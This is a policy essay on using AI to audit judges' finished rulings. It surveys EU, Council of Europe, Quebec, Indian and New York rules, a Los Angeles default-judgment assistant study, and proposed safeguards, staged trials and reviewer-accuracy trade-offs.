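These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for all the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including the administration of justice.

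Whether an AI auditor of finished judgments is high-risk depends on who uses it and why. If an appeal judge uses its flags to decide whether a lower court misapplied a statute, the system is helping a judicial authority apply the law to facts, so the high-risk category fits well. The earlier ruling by another judge doesn't obviously change this. A tool that a company sells to journalists or lawyers for checking published judgments would probably fall outside the category, because it isn't meant to assist a court.

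Article 6(3) of the Act, however, exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk of harm. One exemption covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The supplier of a pattern-based auditor could argue that this describes its product almost exactly, since a person reviews every flag.

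That argument is open to two good objections. A flag is meant to make someone reconsider a ruling, so the system may well materially influence the outcome, especially if reviewers accept flags without enough checking. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and under EU data protection law profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, so an auditor that scored named judges would probably lose the exemption. A cautious court should assume that its auditor is high-risk.

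If a government used flags to decide judges' promotions, the Act's separate category for employment could also apply, because it covers systems that evaluate people's performance at work. Lawyers might dispute whether a judge's office counts as employment.

### Council of Europe and UNESCO guidance

CEPEJ's guidelines, adopted in December 2025, come closer than most to accepting AI auditing. They suggest that software built for courts could automatically flag possible legal inconsistencies. In the most advanced phase of adoption, generative AI could identify possible inconsistencies in highly standardized cases for a judge to review. CEPEJ recommends starting with pilots in areas such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents.

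The guidelines also protect judges from pressure. AI output may never bind a judge, and judges may opt out of receiving suggestions. Courts may not require judges to justify departing from an AI recommendation, whereas some Chinese courts demand a written explanation. CEPEJ also advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible, which is a sensible precaution for an auditor that can write fluent arguments.

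It is less clear how a judge's right to opt out would apply to AI auditing. Judges who make many mistakes may be the most likely to refuse checks. The right most naturally covers suggestions to a judge who is still deciding a case. It would be odd if a trial judge could use it to stop an appeal court from examining a published ruling with whatever tools it chose. CEPEJ also wants procedural law to determine when courts use AI, so that judges don't have to switch it on themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the use of AI must not be mandatory.

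CEPEJ's guidelines would limit generative AI to technical support in cases that involve fundamental rights, children or imprisonment. A court could probably still use it to find a prison sentence above the legal maximum, but perhaps not to question the judge's reasoning. That caution is understandable, but it restricts auditing in the cases where an error does the most harm. The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they don't directly address statistical models that predict reversals.

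UNESCO's guidance is more general. Its consultation draft, UNESCO (2024), cites a 2023 survey in which 44 percent of people working in justice systems already used AI tools at work, while only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. The final guidelines contain 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. Auditability here means that people can inspect the AI, so the principle would apply to an AI that audits judges but does not particularly support auditing them.

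### Quebec's guidelines and India's draft rules

Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI on September 4, 2026. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) describes them as recommendations to judges, particularly while the courts lack a secure, authorized tool of their own. The newspaper La Presse had reported in March that a Quebec ruling cited cases that did not exist.

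Under the Quebec courts' guidelines, judges may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have written, or to find information in specified sources. They should not use it to assess evidence, decide the outcome or write the reasons, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The judge remains fully responsible for every citation, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used".

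These guidelines leave judges little room to use a language model to audit legal reasoning. Judges should not give draft judgments to AI tools, so they could not upload a draft to a commercial chatbot to check for mistakes. An appeal judge who let a model decide whether the trial judge was wrong would be using it to determine the outcome. Ordinary software that looks up citations in a database is not generative AI, so a judge could still use it to catch the kind of error that La Presse reported. The guidelines address judges' own use of AI and were not written for a separate office that audits published rulings.

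India's proposed rules could restrict auditing more. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would take effect in the Supreme Court on a date the Chief Justice chooses, with separate dates for the High Courts and the courts below them. The text was still a draft on June 16, 2026, when the Supreme Court extended the public comment period.

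Regulation 16 of the draft creates a presumption in favor of responsible AI adoption, while Regulation 4 makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgment", according to IndiaLaw. But the draft prohibits using AI to predict the outcome of disputes, according to TelecomLive's *SC’s draft rules allow AI in courts, bar it in decision-making*. A broad reading of this ban would rule out statistical auditors, which rely on such predictions.

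DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* explains that the draft also prohibits AI surveillance of judges and the use of "black box" systems where they may affect liberty or legal rights. A one-time check of a published ruling is hard to call surveillance, but a permanent record of each judge's flagged rulings would look much more like it. The safest design under the Indian draft would be a narrow program that applied a visible rule, such as a statutory limit on a fine, and kept no scores for individual judges.

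### New York's bill on judicial discipline

A New York bill would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", such as a case or statute that doesn't exist, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges could still use AI. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the result, then decide whether to impose a sanction. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill in November 2026 and plans to push for it to pass in the 2027 session.

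Many judges could face this risk if other states copied the bill. In a Northwestern University survey that the newspaper cites, more than 60 percent of responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22 percent used them weekly or daily.

The bill would give people a reason to use an auditor, although it does not create one. Journalists and losing parties could run a citation checker on every order a judge had issued and report any citation with no match. The commission would need to check each report before treating the judge as a suspect, because a missing match does not prove that an authority is fictitious. Judges would also have a strong reason to run the same check before signing an order, and doing so would probably prevent more harm than any later punishment.

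Disciplining judges for citing nonexistent cases is easier to defend than disciplining them for most other legal errors, because whether a case exists is a question of fact that judges can check without giving up their freedom to interpret the law. The threat to independence would be far greater if a legislature also allowed discipline for rulings that auditing software flagged as wrongly reasoned. A judge facing a close question would then have to consider how the software might assess the answer as well as what the law required.

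## What a court would need before letting AI audit its judges

An AI's flag helps a litigant only if someone with authority acts on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed recent designs, developed with judges and attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which is also testing the Learned Hand assistant. It covers debt cases in which the defendant never responds, so the company suing can ask to win by default. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. Staff check up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year against more than a dozen legal requirements, and have about four minutes per request.

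Researchers trained law students to recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4 percent, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10 percent, it should have awarded less money, and 32 percent contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted judgment.

The team's Default Assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check a case file against seven requirements. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages and copies out the passages that apply. Ordinary software then searches the original file for each passage and discards any it cannot find, which should keep invented quotations away from the reviewer. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the remaining passages. The court would use the tool before granting judgment, but the researchers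 tested it on closed cases. Each correct flag therefore marked a judgment that the court should not have granted as it stood.

### Following one flag to a remedy

Suppose a company sues a man in March 2024 over a credit card debt. It says he last paid in May 2020, which would put the lawsuit within the four-year limit. He does not respond, and the court orders him to pay $4,800. But an account statement on page 41 of the file shows he last paid in November 2019, so the company sued four months too late. An auditor flags the judgment and quotes both dates.

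A reviewer can confirm the date on page 41 in a minute, but the date alone is not enough to cancel the judgment, because the company may have a record of a later payment. The court should notify both sides and give the company, say, two weeks to produce that record. A judge then sets the judgment aside or leaves it in place, and gives reasons. If the company has already taken money from the man's wages, the order must address repayment. The court also records whether the flag was right, so that it can keep tracking the auditor's accuracy.

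### Who should receive the flag

If the judge receives the flag before signing, correcting the mistake takes almost no effort. This works best for dates, sums, citations and missing documents. The main risk is that the judge accepts a false flag and neither party learns why the result changed. The legal change is small. A court rule would have to permit confidential software in chambers and require a record of each flag. Quebec's courts would also have to revise their advice that judges should not give draft judgments to AI tools.

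An appeal court could correct a misreading of the law that many trial judges share. But the man in the example never responded to the lawsuit or appealed. To help him, the appeal court would need the power to review a ruling that nobody had appealed, within a fixed time and after hearing both sides. It would then risk acting as the absent party's lawyer. If a ruling is already under appeal, it might be enough to require that both sides see the AI's flag.

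The parties can contest any kind of error and may know facts missing from the file. But someone who ignored a lawsuit may also ignore a letter about a flag, while a company with lawyers could use every flag that favors it, including false ones. The law would have to require the court to notify both sides at the same time, allow a short new period for a challenge, and offer a simple form for people without lawyers.

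The public cannot reopen a judgment, but journalists and legislators can press for action on a pattern, such as a debt buyer that regularly sues after the filing deadline. Publishing unreviewed flags could discredit sound rulings, so a rule should limit publication to confirmed errors and totals. France's ban on profiling judges would restrict publication further.

It is best to send the flag on the debt judgment to the judge, because the error is easy to check and the defendant is absent. A flag about a new reading of a statute would be better sent to the appeal court after the ruling, since an earlier flag might discourage the judge from departing from the usual view.

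### Copus's four reforms

Copus proposes four reforms for the US federal appeals courts, all based on estimates of how often a court reverses similar cases. One is to send panel decisions that depart widely from the estimate to the court's other judges. At present, the main warning is a dissent. In Copus's Ninth Circuit data, the court reheard 12 of the 83 published decisions with a dissent, but only 3 of the 415 without one.

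Another reform is the public "high-risk" list of unpublished decisions. Copus models it on a list Congress created to embarrass slow judges, which shows how many motions each federal trial judge has left undecided for more than six months. The comparison is weak because a decision's distance from a model's estimate depends partly on how good the model is, whereas a motion's age is a fact. Copus also acknowledges disagreement about whether the six-month list has worked.

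The remaining reforms would give difficult cases more attention, whether or not anyone has made an error. Courts would publish more opinions in cases with an estimate near 50 percent, which suggests that the law is unsettled. The existing criteria for publication are vague, and Copus finds that different panels can disagree about whether to publish in more than 30 percent of civil cases. Courts would also decide which appeals go to staff attorneys by predicted difficulty, rather than by whether the person appealing lacks a lawyer. A promising appeal by someone without a lawyer might then go straight to a judge's chambers, perhaps with a lawyer appointed to argue it.

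Copus thinks the estimates could spread even if courts did nothing, because parties might start citing them in briefs and petitions. That would be a poor way to begin, since wealthy litigants would get them first and the court would not have tested the model.

### A secure place to try the models

Judges need to see how the models fail before they can set rules for an auditor. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), an article in Lawfare, proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges and staff could put the same question to several companies' most advanced models. Contracts would bar the companies from keeping the courts' data, training on it or profiling users, and would require notice of important changes to a model. The system would record which model version gave each answer, because an update can make a result impossible to repeat.

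Ho and Martin consider several alternatives. A ban would leave judges less able to assess how litigants use AI. Judges who use personal accounts could expose their deliberations to a company with a case before the court. Legal research products are familiar, but when the researchers asked for all federal crimes, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that don't exist. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own sentencing model for more than $7 million, but American courts probably lack the technical capacity to do the same. Stanford's version of the playground is much cheaper, serving nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees.

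Two of their tests are especially relevant to auditing. When a question misdescribed a precedent, the model accepted the error and based its answer on it. An auditor with that weakness might clear a wrong ruling because a brief misdescribed a case. In the other test, an AI agent took 18 minutes to write a well-organized memo about a regulatory change that had drawn 88,800 public comments. A judge who read only the memo, and not the record of the agent's work, would not have known that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search.

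State courts have already had something similar. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened a private test site in January 2025, according to its *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). NCSC has since closed the site, explaining that courts had become more comfortable and confident with AI. That confidence does not show that AI is accurate, and a court that wants to audit rulings still needs somewhere to run and score tests.

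In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel, a judge, proposes a design for AI inside a court. The software would keep its AI tools locked until a clerk or staff attorney confirmed they had read the filings and made an initial analysis. Before the court issued a ruling, a model trained only on its past opinions would look for conflicts with the draft, and the judge would decide whether to follow, distinguish or reconsider the earlier case. This would be a limited auditor, reporting inconsistencies only to the judge. It could catch a conflict with a forgotten unpublished decision, but not a mistake the court makes every time. Schlegel would start with small matters and considers current tools unready for complex appeals.

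### Conditions for relying on an auditor

None of the systems described so far clearly meets every condition that a court should set:

| Condition | Closest existing example |
|---|---|
| Agreed definition of error | The Default Assistant meets this for seven requirements. Insight's flags follow written policy, but the office responsible for that policy had not reviewed them by the 2019 audit. |
| Access to the full record | The Default Assistant searches the whole case file, about 55 pages on average. Insight does not search the medical evidence. |
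| Control by the judiciary | Courts run the systems in Shanghai and Kazakhstan, but this does not protect judges from their own superiors. |
| Bar on disciplinary use | No documented example. |
| Reasons that can be checked | The Default Assistant links to passages in the file, and Insight links to the relevant policy. |
| Judge's right to answer | Partly met by Insight, whose users can reject a flag and send feedback. No documented right for a judge to answer a flag on a finished ruling. |
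| Logs | Partly met by Insight, which has recorded its use and its most common flags. |
| Outside testing | Partly met by Insight. The inspector general reviewed the agency's studies and surveyed users, but did not measure how many errors the software missed. |
| A way to switch it off | Partly met by Insight, which appeals staff could choose not to use at the time of the audit. No published rule for when to shut it down. |

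The court has to define error first because it cannot measure anything else without a definition. In Los Angeles, lawyers and court staff revised their written guidelines several times, and the students who applied them still disagreed about the last-payment requirement in 12 percent of cases. Definitions also go out of date. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which could make evidence that is acceptable today insufficient. Worledge and colleagues warn that putting legal rules into software can make them harder to change. Each rule in an auditor should therefore have a named judge responsible for it and a review date.

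Within the judiciary, a court president who also influences judges' careers should not control the auditor. A committee elected by the judges would be safer, with reviewers who do not answer to the team that builds the auditor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends the same separation for reviewers of AI-written software. If the auditor uses a statistical model, the committee could adopt Copus's proposal for an annual public competition to predict the next year's decisions. Scoring the entries by a published rule would make it harder for a designer to choose a model whose flags suited their politics.

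Keeping logs makes the bar on disciplinary use harder to enforce. To test an auditor, the court has to record every flag, the model version, the reviewer's answer and the final result, but anyone who sorted those records by judge would have a scorecard for each one. The court could store judges' names separately and let only an outside tester link them to the records. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers promise not to use data about staff in performance reviews. A law would be stronger, since a later manager could withdraw the promise.

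Keeping logs also costs money. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that the appeals office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months because staff had to update the reports by hand.

A judge should have the right to explain a flagged passage or point to a document before anyone acts on the flag, and should not be penalized for staying silent. The judge may know, for example, that the parties agreed on a payment date at a hearing the auditor has no record of.

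The court needs to set conditions in advance for switching the auditor off, such as an unannounced model change or a month in which most flags prove false. It also has to keep enough trained staff to work without the auditor, or it won't be able to switch it off. Outside testing needs a body with access to court files. A bill in the US Congress would create an AI task force for the federal courts. Its work would include evaluating AI's effect on the accuracy of court records and on litigants' constitutional rights, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*.

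### A staged trial

A court should first test the auditor on closed cases, where a false flag cannot change a pending decision. Reviewers who have not seen the auditor's flags check a sample of rulings for serious errors, and the court compares their findings with the auditor's. The sample has to be large. If 4 percent of rulings contain a serious error, 1,000 rulings will include only about 40. An auditor that caught 32 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 80 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. With 5,000 rulings, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 percent.

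The Los Angeles researchers had three students label each case, and each student took an average of 14 minutes. At that rate, labeling 5,000 rulings would take about 3,500 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Before moving on, a court could reasonably require a sensitivity of at least 70 percent, even at the low end of the range, and require at least half of the flags to be correct. The court should also decide beforehand how it will help people whose closed cases turn out to have been wrongly decided, since some may still be losing wages.

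Next, the auditor reviews new rulings while the court keeps the auditor's flags sealed. The Social Security Administration did something similar with a model that estimated each claimant's chance of winning. Staff used the estimates to decide which cases to handle first but hid them from the people deciding the claims. The model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, although the usual rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent, according to Glaze and colleagues. Testing the auditor this way can reveal such a gap before anyone relies on its flags.

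To pass, the auditor should score within about five percentage points of its results on closed cases and raise false alarms at similar rates for people with and without lawyers. Appeal deadlines will expire while the flags are sealed, so in cases involving prison or eviction, an independent reviewer should open the flags at once, and the court should leave those cases out of the comparison with later appeals.

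In the last stage, judges privately receive flags on a randomly chosen half of their draft rulings. Reviewers who do not know which rulings were in that half then look for errors in the issued versions. The court should continue only if the flagged half contains clearly fewer errors, including any that judges introduced into correct drafts. If flags reduced serious errors from 4 to 2 percent, the court would need about 1,100 rulings in each half to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Los Angeles receives that many default requests in about a month, but a trial that short could miss reviewers' overreliance on the auditor, which may develop only after long use. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

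Ordinary review should continue alongside the AI audit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the checking of US food benefits with AI flags alone and with AI flags plus ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI caught 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 25 with both. When the AI caught 80 percent but reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the real errors it flagged, 17 reached the target with flags alone and 24 with both. The combined method was more vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes because flagged cases were not checked again. Rulings that the AI flagged and reviewers cleared should therefore stay in the court's pool for random review.

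### When the auditor is more accurate than its reviewers

The Los Angeles study contains an example of this problem. In a controlled experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt cases, with or without the Default Assistant's recommendations. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. On the date of last payment, the assistant scored 87 percent, unaided students scored 78 percent, and students who used the assistant scored 88 percent. Students who used it also worked about a quarter faster overall.

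On six of the seven requirements, the students who used the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. They could supervise a tool more accurate than they were because checking a quoted date is much easier than finding it in a long file. On the seventh requirement, whether the request matched the original complaint, they scored 91 percent and the assistant alone scored 93 percent.

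The results also show why a reviewer's agreement should not be enough to cancel a judgment. Of 11 cases that the court should have refused, unaided students rejected 8 and aided students rejected 9. The aid made a clearer difference with valid cases, of which aided students wrongly rejected about 17 and unaided students about 35. Even so, about two-thirds of the aided students' rejections on these serious grounds were wrong, so the company in the earlier example needs its two weeks to reply.

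Suppose an AI auditor flags 100 possible errors and is right about 90 of them. A reviewer who judges each flag correctly 80 percent of the time will reject 26, including 18 that were right. If the reviewer's decision is final, the court gets 80 correct results, ten fewer than if it had accepted every flag. But if the court sends the 26 rejected flags to a second reviewer who is equally skilled and makes independent mistakes, the total rises to about 93. Human review then improves on the auditor's accuracy, and reviewers are still free to reject its flags.

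Reviewers of this quality start to lower accuracy once more than about 94 percent of the auditor's flags are right. If 99 of the 100 flags are right, the same two reviewers will reach only about 96 correct results.

For errors that anyone can check, such as a fine above the legal maximum, the court should improve its reviewers' tools and training before it considers removing the reviewers. It could also let the AI correct such errors automatically unless a party objected. That would save time, but the AI would be deciding cases whenever nobody objected. People with a good defense often stay silent, as default judgments show, so a judge should still sign each correction.

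A court may also find it hard to tell when its AI auditor has become more accurate than its human reviewers. In Los Angeles, pairs of students agreed about the last-payment requirement in 88 percent of cases, and the assistant matched the majority answer in 87 percent. Some of the assistant's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the majority answer. Experts could find out only by rechecking the documents in every case where the two differed.

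Reviewers who rely on a better auditor may also lose the ability to notice when it fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the machine and periodic tests on planted faults. It adds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it.

On disputed questions of law, it may be impossible to say that the auditor is more accurate than the judge. Posner and Saran conclude from their war crimes experiment that whether AI could replace judges may depend less on technical progress than on old disagreements about what judging is. If an auditor objects that a judge made an exception to a harsh rule, its record on dates and fines is not evidence of whether the exception was justified. The reviewing judge should decide that after hearing both sides, and a higher court can correct the decision.
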